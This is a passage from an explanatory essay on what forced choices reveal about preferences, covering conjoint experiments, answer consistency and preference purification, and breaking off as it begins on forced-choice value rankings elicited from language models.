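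Newer methods estimate the circular part instead of discarding it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build it into a reward model. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, estimate the uncertainty in both the circular part and the part that fits a ranking. They replace the usual ranked list with two summaries. The first sorts the options into blocks and ranks only the blocks, and the second lists the pairs in which one option credibly beats the other. Given enough answers, the first summary should put the three options of a 2-to-1 circle in a single block, and the second should list three clear wins that no single ranking can fit.

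## What can be read from choices between bundles of attributes?

A ranking of candidates does not show why voters prefer one to another. The winner may be older, richer and better educated than the loser, and any of these could be the reason. Researchers use conjoint experiments to separate these reasons, and many report the results as a ranking of what people value. The results can predict how an attribute changes a candidate's average share of the vote, but an attribute can raise that share even when most respondents prefer candidates without it.

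### How a conjoint experiment works

Before political scientists adopted the method, they usually changed one or two things in a story and compared reactions. Hainmueller and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which respondents read a news article about an immigrant from either Russia or Mexico. The researchers changed only the immigrant's face, name and country of origin, but respondents could have reacted to the education, language or religion they associate with Russians or Mexicans. Hainmueller and colleagues call such attributes "aliased", because researchers cannot separate their effects.

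Their own experiment on immigration states these attributes openly and varies them all at once:

1. The researchers choose nine attributes, including gender, education, profession, language skills and country of origin, and list the possible values of each.
2. A computer draws a value for every attribute at random, which produces two imaginary immigrants.
3. The respondent, acting as an immigration official, picks which of the two to admit, and then rates each from one to seven.
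4. The respondent does this for five pairs, with new profiles each time.
5. The researchers compare how often profiles with one value won and how often profiles with another value did.

The researchers blocked a few combinations that made no sense, such as doctors who had never been to college. Otherwise the draw is random, so if immigrants with good English win more often, the reason must be their English or what it suggests to respondents. Newer studies use the same design on a larger scale. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, a total of 256,302 proposals.

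An attribute value's marginal mean is the share of the time that profiles with that value win. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the difference between two marginal means when the computer draws each attribute independently. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as an average over all respondents, all combinations of the other attributes and all opponents.

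The AMCE of being a woman is the difference between how often women and men beat a random opponent, and about half of those opponents are women. In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) report that some applied work has confused this difference with the chance that a woman beats a man. The Moral Machine was also a conjoint experiment, but its gender scenarios had no random opponents, which roughly doubled the effect of gender.

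### A majority for the tram, an effect against it

Suppose a town is electing a mayor. Candidates either support or oppose a new tram, and either have experience in office or do not. Sixty percent of voters want the tram but care more about experience, so they consider the tram only if the candidates are equally experienced. The other 40% live along the route and oppose the tram. They decide based on the tram and use experience only to break ties.

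A researcher runs a conjoint experiment with random pairs of candidates. When one candidate supports the tram and the other opposes it, they differ in experience half the time. In those contests, the 60% vote for the more experienced candidate, who is equally likely to support or oppose the tram. In the other half, they vote for the candidate who supports the tram. They therefore choose the pro-tram candidate in 75% of these contests, while the 40% never do. When both candidates hold the same view of the tram, each wins half the time on average.

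| | The 60% who want the tram | The 40% who oppose it | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vote for a pro-tram candidate | 62.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Average vote for an anti-tram candidate | 37.5% | 75% | 52.5% |
| AMCE of supporting the tram | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

Supporting the tram lowers a candidate's average chance of being chosen by five percentage points, even though three in five voters in the town want the tram. The newspaper headline "Voters oppose tram" would misreport the majority's view. Surveying more respondents would not prevent this error, because −0.05 is the correct value of the average marginal component effect (AMCE).

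Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) proved the general result behind such cases. If all profiles are equally likely, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores, which give an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. The 60% give 3 points to an experienced supporter of the tram, 2 to an experienced opponent, 1 to an inexperienced supporter and 0 to an inexperienced opponent. Pro-tram candidates therefore average one point more than anti-tram candidates among the 60%, but two points less among the 40%. The overall difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and dividing it by the number of possible profiles, four, gives an AMCE of −0.05. Bansak and colleagues extended the proof to any distribution of profiles, provided that the two profiles in a pair are drawn independently.

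An AMCE therefore combines the direction of people's preferences with what both sides of the debate call their intensity. The word is slightly misleading, because the AMCE reflects how often an attribute decides people's choices. The 60% might want the tram passionately and an experienced mayor even more, and they would affect the result exactly as people who barely care about the tram would. How often an attribute decides a choice depends on what else the profile lists. If the researcher added a third yes/no attribute, such as honesty, and the 60% put it ahead of the other two, the tram would decide their vote half as often. Their effect would fall from +0.25 to +0.125, and the overall effect would go from −0.05 to −0.125.

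Long profiles can give small minorities great influence. Bansak and colleagues imagine an election with three yes/no attributes, in which 30% of voters decide first on attribute A and want it, and 70% prefer candidates without it but consider it last. The AMCE of A is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.125, or about +0.06, even though most voters would rather not have it. With eight yes/no attributes, a minority of just 1% who decide first on one of them can outweigh a 99% majority who consider it last. Real voters are less rigid, so real reversals are likely to be milder.

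### Vote shares, victories and preferences

Abramson and colleagues concluded that the AMCE reveals little about most questions that interest political scientists. Bansak and colleagues accept the mathematics but think the AMCE is useful because it combines the direction and intensity of preferences. For example, if right-handed people preferred a right-handed president, other things being equal, the great majority of voters would prefer right-handed candidates. That majority might be larger than for any policy, but hardly anyone would vote on that basis. The AMCE would be close to zero, which is a better guide to elections than the size of the majority.

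They also prove that the AMCE equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, if the respondents and profiles in the experiment match the voters and candidates in the election. This holds whatever the structure of people's preferences. In the town, supporting the tram would lower a candidate's vote share by five points on average, assuming people vote as they answer in surveys.

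A vote share is not a victory, however. There are four kinds of contest between a supporter and an opponent of the tram:

| Who has experience? | Vote for the pro-tram candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | pro-tram |
| Neither | 60% | pro-tram |
| Only the pro-tram candidate | 60% | pro-tram |
| Only the anti-tram candidate | 0% | anti-tram |
| Average | 45% | |

The pro-tram candidate wins three contests out of four but averages only 45% of the vote, because they get no votes in the other. Against a random opponent, supporting the tram raises a candidate's chance of winning from 37.5% to 62.5%. A party that fills seats by proportional representation should take the AMCE seriously, but a candidate for mayor would be making a mistake to drop the tram because of it.

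Bansak and colleagues warn against this inference, and against reading a positive AMCE as a majority preference. They also explain why the other quantities are hard to calculate. To find out how often women beat men under majority rule, researchers would need the winner of every possible contest between them. Eight yes/no attributes produce 16,383 contests, so a thousand respondents who each judged twenty pairs would give barely more than one answer per contest. A statistical model can fill these gaps. The share of voters who prefer an attribute is harder to estimate because researchers must classify each person separately. Two candidates differ on a yes/no attribute in only about half the pairs, so a respondent who sees six pairs gives about three relevant answers, and other attributes may have decided any of them. Bansak and colleagues recommend asking people directly.

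That advice would be enough if researchers used the AMCE only to study vote shares. Bansak and colleagues reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87% measured vote shares or individual votes. But Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, objects that most people who run conjoint experiments want to know what respondents prefer. Of the 61 conjoint studies Ganter reviewed, 52 asked about preferences, on subjects as varied as immigration, housing and peace agreements. Nine asked about both preferences and the outcome of a selection process such as an election, and none asked only about the outcome. All but two of the 61 used the AMCE or something derived from it. The two reviews do not conflict, since one covers research on voting and the other covers conjoint experiments, but Ganter's is the relevant one for judging how people read conjoint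 results.

Ganter also objects that the AMCE calculation includes pairs in which both profiles have the same value of an attribute, although the choice between them reveals nothing about preferences for that attribute. The more values an attribute has, the fewer such pairs there are. If every value is equally likely, the AMCE cannot exceed 1 − 1/L, where L is the number of values. The limit is 0.50 for an attribute with two values and 0.83 for one with six. In Hainmueller and colleagues' experiment on presidential candidates, military service had two values and religion had six. Suppose that veterans and non-veterans differed by 20 points in how often they beat candidates from the other group, and that members of two religions differed by 20 points in how often they beat candidates of other religions. The AMCE would be 10 points for military service and about 17 for religion. Ranking the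 attributes by AMCE would put religion first only because the researchers had listed more religions.

Ganter's alternative, the average component preference (ACP), leaves these pairs out. It is the percentage of choices that profiles with one value win against profiles with a different value, minus 50 percentage points. When Ganter applied it to the immigration experiment, an immigrant's plans for work mattered most and gender least. The ACP solves the problem of unequal lists, but not the problem of the tram. Pro-tram candidates win 45% of the choices against anti-tram candidates, so the ACP is −0.05, the same as the AMCE. As Bansak and colleagues point out, the ACP also mixes the direction of preferences with their intensity.

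### Can a model find out who prefers what?

In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) try to recover the quantity that Bansak and colleagues had considered impossible to recover. They return to random utility, in which choices depend on how much each profile is worth to the respondent and on random noise. A neural network uses characteristics such as party, age, income and education to estimate how much weight each respondent gives to each attribute. Because it pools people with similar characteristics, it can produce an estimate for someone who made only three choices. These estimates depend on the assumption that a profile's worth is the sum of the worth of its attributes.

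They applied the model to an experiment by Saha and Weeks in which 1,191 people judged candidates for office. The average effects of a candidate's gender and of describing the candidate as empathetic were both close to zero, but the preferences behind those averages were quite different. According to the model, 83% of respondents preferred women, while 49% favoured the empathetic description and 51% were against it. Gender accounted for about 3% of what drove the typical respondent's choices, compared with 66% for how much policy change the candidate proposed.

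The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts everyone whose estimated weight is even slightly above zero. Among Republican men, the average weight in favour of a woman was 0.03. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a man with that weight would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man 51% of the time. Among Democratic women, the average was 0.19, which gives 55%. Many of these people might well answer "no preference" if they could.

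The model can also miss disagreement, because it gives the same weights to any two people with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose that 55% of people preferred women and 45% preferred men, but that age, party and income did not predict who preferred which. The model would assign everybody a slight preference for women, and the results would show near-unanimity. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they capture differences only as far as recorded characteristics predict them. Their finding that 100% of respondents favoured hard-working candidates is plausible anyway, but the model may have missed disagreement about gender.

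Acharya and colleagues separate direction from weight more convincingly in their second example. In an experiment by Graham and Svolik, 1,605 Americans chose between candidates for state legislatures, some of whom had taken undemocratic positions. Graham and Svolik concluded that only 11.7% of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. Acharya and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of respondents favoured any of the seven undemocratic actions. The average weights show how these findings can both be true. Belonging to the respondent's own party was worth +0.66, abusing executive orders −0.46 and prosecuting journalists −0.80. A voter with these weights would choose their own party's candidate over an otherwise identical rival 55% of the time if their party's candidate abused executive orders, and 47% of the time if that candidate prosecuted journalists. Such a voter dislikes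 both actions but still often votes for people who commit them, so it would be wrong to infer from the votes that the voter does not value democracy.

In a third application, the model used people's choices between tax plans to estimate how much more they wanted the rich to pay than the poor. These estimates correlated well with the tax rates that the same people had named as ideal, which were not used in the model. On taxes, bundled choices and direct questions seem to measure much the same thing.

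### Why the mix of profiles matters

The effect of the tram was negative because half the candidates lacked experience. If 90% of them have it instead, two random candidates will be equally experienced 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the 60% who support the tram will decide by it much more often. The tram's effect among them rises from +0.25 to +0.41, while its effect among opponents stays at −0.50. The overall AMCE becomes 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 0.50, or about +0.05. It turns positive when the share of experienced candidates passes about 79%, even though nobody in the town has changed their mind.

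Most researchers do not choose this mix deliberately. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, found that 88% of conjoint articles in political science journals between 2014 and 2018 made all values of each attribute equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice. Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended equal probabilities unless there was a strong reason to use others.

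De la Cuesta and colleagues tested whether this matters by reanalysing a 2019 experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates, some running for president and some for Congress. Being a woman lowered a presidential candidate's chance of being chosen by 2.4 percentage points but made no difference for Congress (−0.09 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6). However, most of the imaginary Republicans held views on abortion that are rare among real Republican politicians. Two thirds were neutral on abortion or supported the right to it, whereas the researchers found only one supporter and two neutrals among 296 actual Republican legislators.

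When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble members of the 115th Congress, the null result for gender was replaced by a disadvantage for Republican women and an advantage for Democratic women. The result for presidential candidates barely changed, because the effect of gender there depended little on the other attributes. An unrealistic mix of attributes distorts an AMCE only if the attribute's effect depends on the other attributes, whether the profile's own or its opponent's, and the mix differs from the one of interest.

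Someone who wants to predict votes can look up which candidates actually run, though even that may be difficult. De la Cuesta and colleagues had to use sitting legislators because nobody had collected all the necessary facts about losing candidates. For a question about values, it is unclear where the right mix of cases would come from. Researchers studying whether people care more about the age or the number of accident victims could show the victims of typical accidents, an even mix, or only the hardest cases. Each could produce a different ranking, and none is the natural choice for measuring people's values.

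### Guessing what the profile leaves out

A conjoint experiment reduces aliasing by stating more attributes, but no profile can state them all, and respondents may infer the ones left out. De la Cuesta and colleagues describe the two explanations that researchers give when voters reject female candidates. In taste-based discrimination, voters dislike having women in office. In statistical discrimination, voters assume, rightly or wrongly, that a female candidate supports certain policies, and they vote based on those policies. A ranking of men above women would therefore reflect the values of voters who discriminate by taste, but only the policy assumptions of those who discriminate statistically.

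If the effect comes from respondents guessing at what the profiles leave out, it should shrink when the profiles include more information. Ono and Burden's profiles listed thirteen attributes, including four policy positions. Women still did slightly worse overall, by 1.25 points, which Ono and Burden took as evidence of taste rather than guessing. The argument is reasonable, but respondents could have guessed at anything outside the thirteen attributes, such as how a candidate would fare against a hostile opponent.

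A 2017 experiment by Peterson varied how much information 1,059 respondents saw about candidates. They always saw a candidate's party, together with one, three, five, seven or nine other attributes drawn at random. Party mattered less as the number of attributes grew, evidently because respondents had used it partly as a substitute for facts they lacked. De la Cuesta and colleagues found that two attributes, the candidate's positions on abortion and government spending, accounted for most of the decline in party's effect. An experiment that left these out would make people look more partisan than one that included them.

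The same thing may have happened with empathy in Saha and Weeks's experiment. The model classed 56% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans as favouring empathetic candidates, which Acharya and colleagues interpret as Republicans penalising empathy. However, the profiles did not state the candidate's party, so some Republicans may have assumed that a candidate described as empathetic was a Democrat and voted against the candidate for that reason. Repeating the experiment with party labels would show whether they object to empathy itself.

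Hainmueller and colleagues consider it an advantage that a profile with many attributes gives respondents several ways to justify a choice, so they have less reason to hide an unpopular motive. Someone who would never say that they prefer men can pick the man and point to his profession. This makes conjoint experiments useful for detecting prejudice, but it also makes it more likely that respondents would reject the resulting ranking.

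### Ranking more profiles, or choosing none

Researchers have recently changed the format of respondents' answers in two ways. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, asked people to rank several profiles instead of picking one of two. A ranking of three profiles contains three pairwise comparisons, a ranking of four contains six, and a ranking of six contains fifteen. The researchers split each ranking into these pairs and calculated the AMCE as usual.

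In Robinson and colleagues' first study, respondents judged candidates for the House of Representatives and plans for the federal budget. One group made six choices between two profiles and another ranked four sets of three, so everyone saw twelve profiles. A second study compared sets of two, four and six. The AMCEs were similar throughout, but rankings made them more precise. Standard errors were 12–13% smaller with three profiles than with two, and up to 55% smaller with six. Matching that precision with choices between two profiles would require roughly 30% more respondents in the first case and five times as many in the second. Robinson and colleagues recommend four profiles for most purposes, since longer lists are harder to rank consistently.

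The method assumes that how a respondent orders two profiles does not depend on which other profiles are shown, an assumption that decoys violate. Fewer than 25% of the tests in the second study showed a violation, even with six profiles, and excluding the respondents who showed violations hardly changed the results. The method also assumes that preferences are transitive, but a single ranking cannot reveal a cycle, because anyone ranking three profiles has to put one of them first.

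In the town, rankings would estimate the same −0.05 with a smaller margin of error, but greater precision does not make the AMCE a better measure of what most people prefer. Robinson and colleagues use their rankings to estimate averages. Rankings of three or more options can also reveal what different types of people want, so the same data might help separate the 60% from the 40%.

The other change is to let people choose neither profile. Forced choice resembles an election only if everyone votes. Miller and Ziegler (2024), in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, show that allowing abstention can alter both the size and the sign of an AMCE. The difference depends on how many people would rather abstain than pick a profile without the attributes they want, and on how those people rank the options. They replicated two conjoint experiments and found that leaving out a realistic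 abstention option could change the estimates. Miller and Ziegler (2022) registered a design for one such test, which repeats an experiment on which news stories people select and randomly assigns respondents either to pick one of two stories or to pick one or neither.

In the town example, letting people abstain can change the sign of the AMCE. Suppose that opponents of the tram would stay at home when both candidates support it, because they want neither. A forced choice makes them pick one, and the pick counts as a vote for a pro-tram candidate. If they may abstain, pro-tram candidates lose all of these votes, and the effect among opponents goes from −0.50 to −0.75. When 90% of candidates are experienced, the overall AMCE falls from about +0.05 to −0.05.

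Allowing abstention improves the forecast of an election in which people can stay at home, but it does not bring the AMCE closer to the majority's view in this case, since 60% of the town still wants the tram. To learn how many voters want a tram, the researcher would do better to ask them directly, with "no preference" as one of the answers.

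## Do respondents repeat their choices and endorse the ranking?

Researchers who compute a ranking from people's choices usually ask each question only once, so they cannot tell whether respondents would give the same answer again. In conjoint experiments, about a quarter of respondents change their answer even when they are asked the same question again within minutes.

### The same question, minutes later

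*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published experiments on subjects such as immigration, climate agreements and housing. Each of 3,289 Americans took two of them. In each experiment, respondents judged five pairs of profiles and then saw the first pair again, with left and right swapped. They picked the same profile 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across experiments. Random choices would match 50% of the time. In the team's thirteen surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

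Inattention is unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers had already dropped people who failed an attention check. The complexity of the questions probably matters more. In another survey, people answered the same questions twice, about a week apart. They repeated 79.5% of their conjoint choices, compared with 86.7% to 97.4% of their answers to ordinary questions about parties and policies.

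The overall results were much more stable than the individual answers. The eight experiments produced 170 AMCEs (the average effects of single attributes), and in the typical experiment the new estimates correlated at 0.9 with the published ones. So a ranking can replicate closely even when many respondents contradict themselves within minutes.

### What 75% agreement implies

Suppose that every respondent has a definite preference in every pair but reports the wrong profile with probability τ. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong:

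agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

If agreement is 75%, τ is 0.146, so about 15% of answers are swapped. The figure is lower than 25% because a swap in either answer alone makes the two disagree.

Swapped answers make effects look smaller. Suppose 55% of respondents truly prefer a candidate who is a veteran, and 45% prefer that candidate in otherwise similar contests where the candidate is not a veteran. If 14.6% of answers are swapped, the veteran's measured support is 0.55 × 0.854 + 0.45 × 0.146, or 53.5%, and the non-veteran's is 46.5%. A true effect of 0.10 therefore appears as about 0.07. In general, swapping multiplies an effect by 1 − 2τ, where τ is the share of answers swapped, so researchers can recover the true effect by dividing the measured effect by 1 − 2τ.

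This correction always increases the magnitude of an AMCE without changing its sign. It also doesn't change the order of the attributes if the error rate is the same for all of them. Clayton and colleagues found no evidence that agreement depended systematically on which attributes a pair of profiles showed.

Signs can change when researchers compare groups with different error rates, as in this invented example:

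| | Agreement when asked twice | Observed effect | 1 − 2τ | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger respondents | 68% | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Older respondents | 82% | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.175 |

Clayton and colleagues often found that younger, male and non-white respondents were less likely to give the same answer when a question was repeated. Correcting for this inconsistency can reverse a comparison between groups, so that an attribute that seemed to matter more to older respondents turns out to matter more to younger ones. Of the 4,422 differences between groups that they corrected, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign. In one experiment, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, and the correction reversed this difference.

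The correction assumes that every respondent has a preference but sometimes misreports it. Agreement would also be 75% if half the respondents had firm preferences and the other half chose at random every time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). An observed effect of 0.07 would then already be the correct average of 0.14 among people with preferences and zero among the rest, and the corrected figure of 0.10 would be wrong for both groups and for the average.

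If indifference caused the contradictions, they should be more common when two profiles are similar. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic pattern of that kind, which is some evidence against indifference as the cause. However, they measured similarity the same way for everyone, and a particular voter can find two very different candidates equally attractive.

People who always break ties by the same attribute, much as Slovic's students did, will make the same choices every time, so higher agreement would not prove that people have preferences either.

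### Choosing between patients over two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the same six pairs appeared in every session. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, these six pairs appeared twice per session.

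In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, was underweight, had one elderly dependent and would be able to work 20 hours a week. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three years, was obese, had no dependents and would be able to work 40 hours. The first patient received 53% of all choices. On average, participants chose the patient they themselves picked more often 86% of the time, compared with at least 99% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed.

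The 86% is not directly comparable with the 77% from the conjoint experiments, because a person who picks one patient 86% of the time will give the same answer on two random occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Allowing for differences between participants raises this to about 80%, close to the conjoint figure for a gap of one week. A person who chose by tossing a coin twenty times would score about 59% rather than 50%, because whichever side came up more often would count as the usual choice.

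Participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them, so accidental clicks explain little of the inconsistency. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair above, compared with 9.1 when they kept to it. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute. People were less consistent when the two patients had nearly equal scores under the model (the correlation between the gap in scores and consistency was 0.43). Boerstler and colleagues note that some participants may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case switching is compatible with a stable view.

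Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, and they did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The true rate may be higher, because 1,227 people had passed the attention checks and those who kept returning were probably more diligent.

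The researchers also estimated each person's weights separately for every session. They then split participants at the median twice, first by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and then by how stable the choices implied by their weights were across sessions. The two measures usually agreed, but 49 people were in the more consistent half on the repeated pairs and the less stable half on the weights, and 55 showed the opposite pattern. A person can therefore repeat a few answers even though the importance they give the attributes has shifted, or change their answers on nearly equal options when that importance has barely changed.

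Some of the apparent shift is estimation error, because 60 choices are too few to estimate someone's weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this error by simulating participants who each followed a fixed rule. Models trained on different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of all possible pairs. For real participants the figure was 80%, only slightly higher than the 73% for models of two different people.

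Many of Keswani's participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their early answers are the better guide to their values. Their later answers would be a better guide if they had instead worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

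### What people do when they see the conflict

In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that caught the statistician Leonard Savage in a contradiction. In one version, a person draws one of a hundred tickets and chooses first between gambles 1 and 2, then between gambles 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
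| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same, so only the first eleven tickets should matter, and on those the two pairs are identical. The rule that people should ignore outcomes they will get either way is called the sure-thing principle, and it was part of Savage's own theory. The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) describes how Savage thought it over, kept his first choice and reversed the second, and he later wrote that he had "corrected an error."

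Most people are harder to persuade. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people arguments for the side they had not taken and let them choose again, and violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the gambles were imaginary, but Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, found the same persistence among 147 people with a financial incentive to choose sincerely.

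Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the rules before testing whether they followed them. The experiment, with 110 participants, had three stages:

1. Participants saw six rules of consistent choice, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided for each whether they wanted it to choose on their behalf. About 85% did. They also saw an absurd opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". About 10% selected these.
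2. They chose between gambles that tend to make people break the rules.
3. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the two side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

Wanting to follow a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. The table shows how they responded to conflicts between the rule and their choices. The rows do not add up to 100% because a few people both dropped the rule and changed their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

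| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble should not change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
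| All absurd rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

People who broke transitivity mostly saw their choices as the mistake, as did those who broke the rule about irrelevant alternatives, which decoys can lead people to do. Only a third of people changed their choices when they broke the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence.

The last row shows that people changed their choices to obey an absurd rule in a fifth of the conflicts, so some of the 47% may also reflect deference to whatever rule was on the screen. Some participants may also have switched because they were indifferent. They could not say that two gambles were equally good, and an indifferent person loses nothing by switching to satisfy a rule. One participant said the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most", and switched them all. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment cannot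 identify indifference.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People revised their choices more readily to follow a sensible rule than to follow its absurd opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

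In another recent experiment, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* left out the absurd rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by contrast. It also let people revise whether or not they had selected the rule, and used gambles that gave them a reason to break it. For example, someone who fears regret judges a gamble partly by what they would miss by turning down the other one. The gamble's appeal then depends on the alternative, so a single ranking may not capture this person's choices.

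Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and did not endorse the rule at the end, and as a mistake if the person changed their choices and endorsed the rule. Roughly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Even for transitivity, more people broke the rule intentionally than by mistake.

The two experiments are compatible, because Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a chance to revise only to people who had already said they wanted the rule. But the difference in results means that the share of violations people disown depends on which gambles they see and how researchers present the rules, much as the original choices did.

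People can also accept a rule of consistency but reject a ranking that satisfies it, because they object to the ranking's content. A ranking of executives above homeless people is transitive, yet many Moral Machine users who had favoured executives moved the slider to equal treatment. An experiment about gambles and rules will not reveal such objections.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

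Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, sees the cycle and agrees that one of the choices has to change. Reversing the first choice puts B on top, reversing the second puts C on top, and reversing the third puts A on top. All three rankings are consistent, so accepting transitivity gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

One way to choose among them is to ask what the person would want under better conditions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler do this when they argue that governments and firms should steer people towards options that would make them better off by their own judgment. They describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call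 this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Economists who use this method treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and use the result as the measure of the person's welfare.

Infante and colleagues object that people may have no definite preferences left once their mistakes are removed. In one of their examples, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at $3.12 (the median). Students who first received the mug as a gift wanted $7.12 to give it up. Both groups could go home with the same things, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference, but we still can't tell whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

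In another example, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. Hunger made one feature of the snack more vivid, just as a forced choice can make one attribute of a patient more prominent. The workers knew what apples and Mars bars taste like and had not miscalculated anything, so more information or better logic would not obviously settle which snack they really wanted.

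According to Infante and colleagues, purification therefore assumes that each person has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences that a faulty psychological shell blocks. Economists who rely on this agent take its rationality for granted without explaining its psychology or how it would form preferences. Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria example illustrates the difficulty. They say that the customers lack well-formed preferences because their choices depend on how the food is arranged, but they also want the arrangement to serve the customers' own judgments.

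Some inconsistencies are mistakes, and the critique does not apply to them. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they choose the more expensive of two contracts for the same electricity, because everyone would rather pay less and the price can be checked. A respondent who misreads a profile and picks the wrong patient has also made a mistake, which reflection can correct. But there is no independent answer to a choice between a patient who has waited longer and one who would live longer.

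Hausman defended purified preferences in a published comment. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, based on the difference between procedural rationality (how people reason) and structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). On the structural account, purified preferences do not require an inner agent who reasons perfectly, which answers the psychological objection. But coherence alone still does not select one of the three rankings that would resolve the cycle. The person's other values might do so, if they are definite enough.

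*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles for inferring people's welfare from their choices. The first is that what is good for a person should not depend on the context of the choice. The second, consumer sovereignty, treats people's choices as authoritative. Both are hard to keep when choices change with the context. If a participant gives the kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Thursday, with nothing relevant changed, a researcher who accepts both answers has to say that the better choice depends on the day. To avoid that conclusion, the researcher has to overrule one of the answers, and needs a reason other than the choices themselves.

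## Do language models hold the value rankings that forced choices draw from them?

A language model will answer the same moral question hundreds of times, which few people would do. Researchers can therefore easily test whether its ranking stays the same when they reword the question, swap its options or repeat it, tests that human rankings often fail. The best-known ranking drawn from a model's forced choices comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When other researchers offered GPT-4o a neutral answer, it rated people from every country equally.

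### How lives get an exchange rate

Each question described two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues usually repeated a question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders so that a tendency to answer "A" would cancel out. Their main experiments covered 500 outcomes and 23 models.

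They then fitted a form of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has an average utility, μ, and its own amount of noise, σ:

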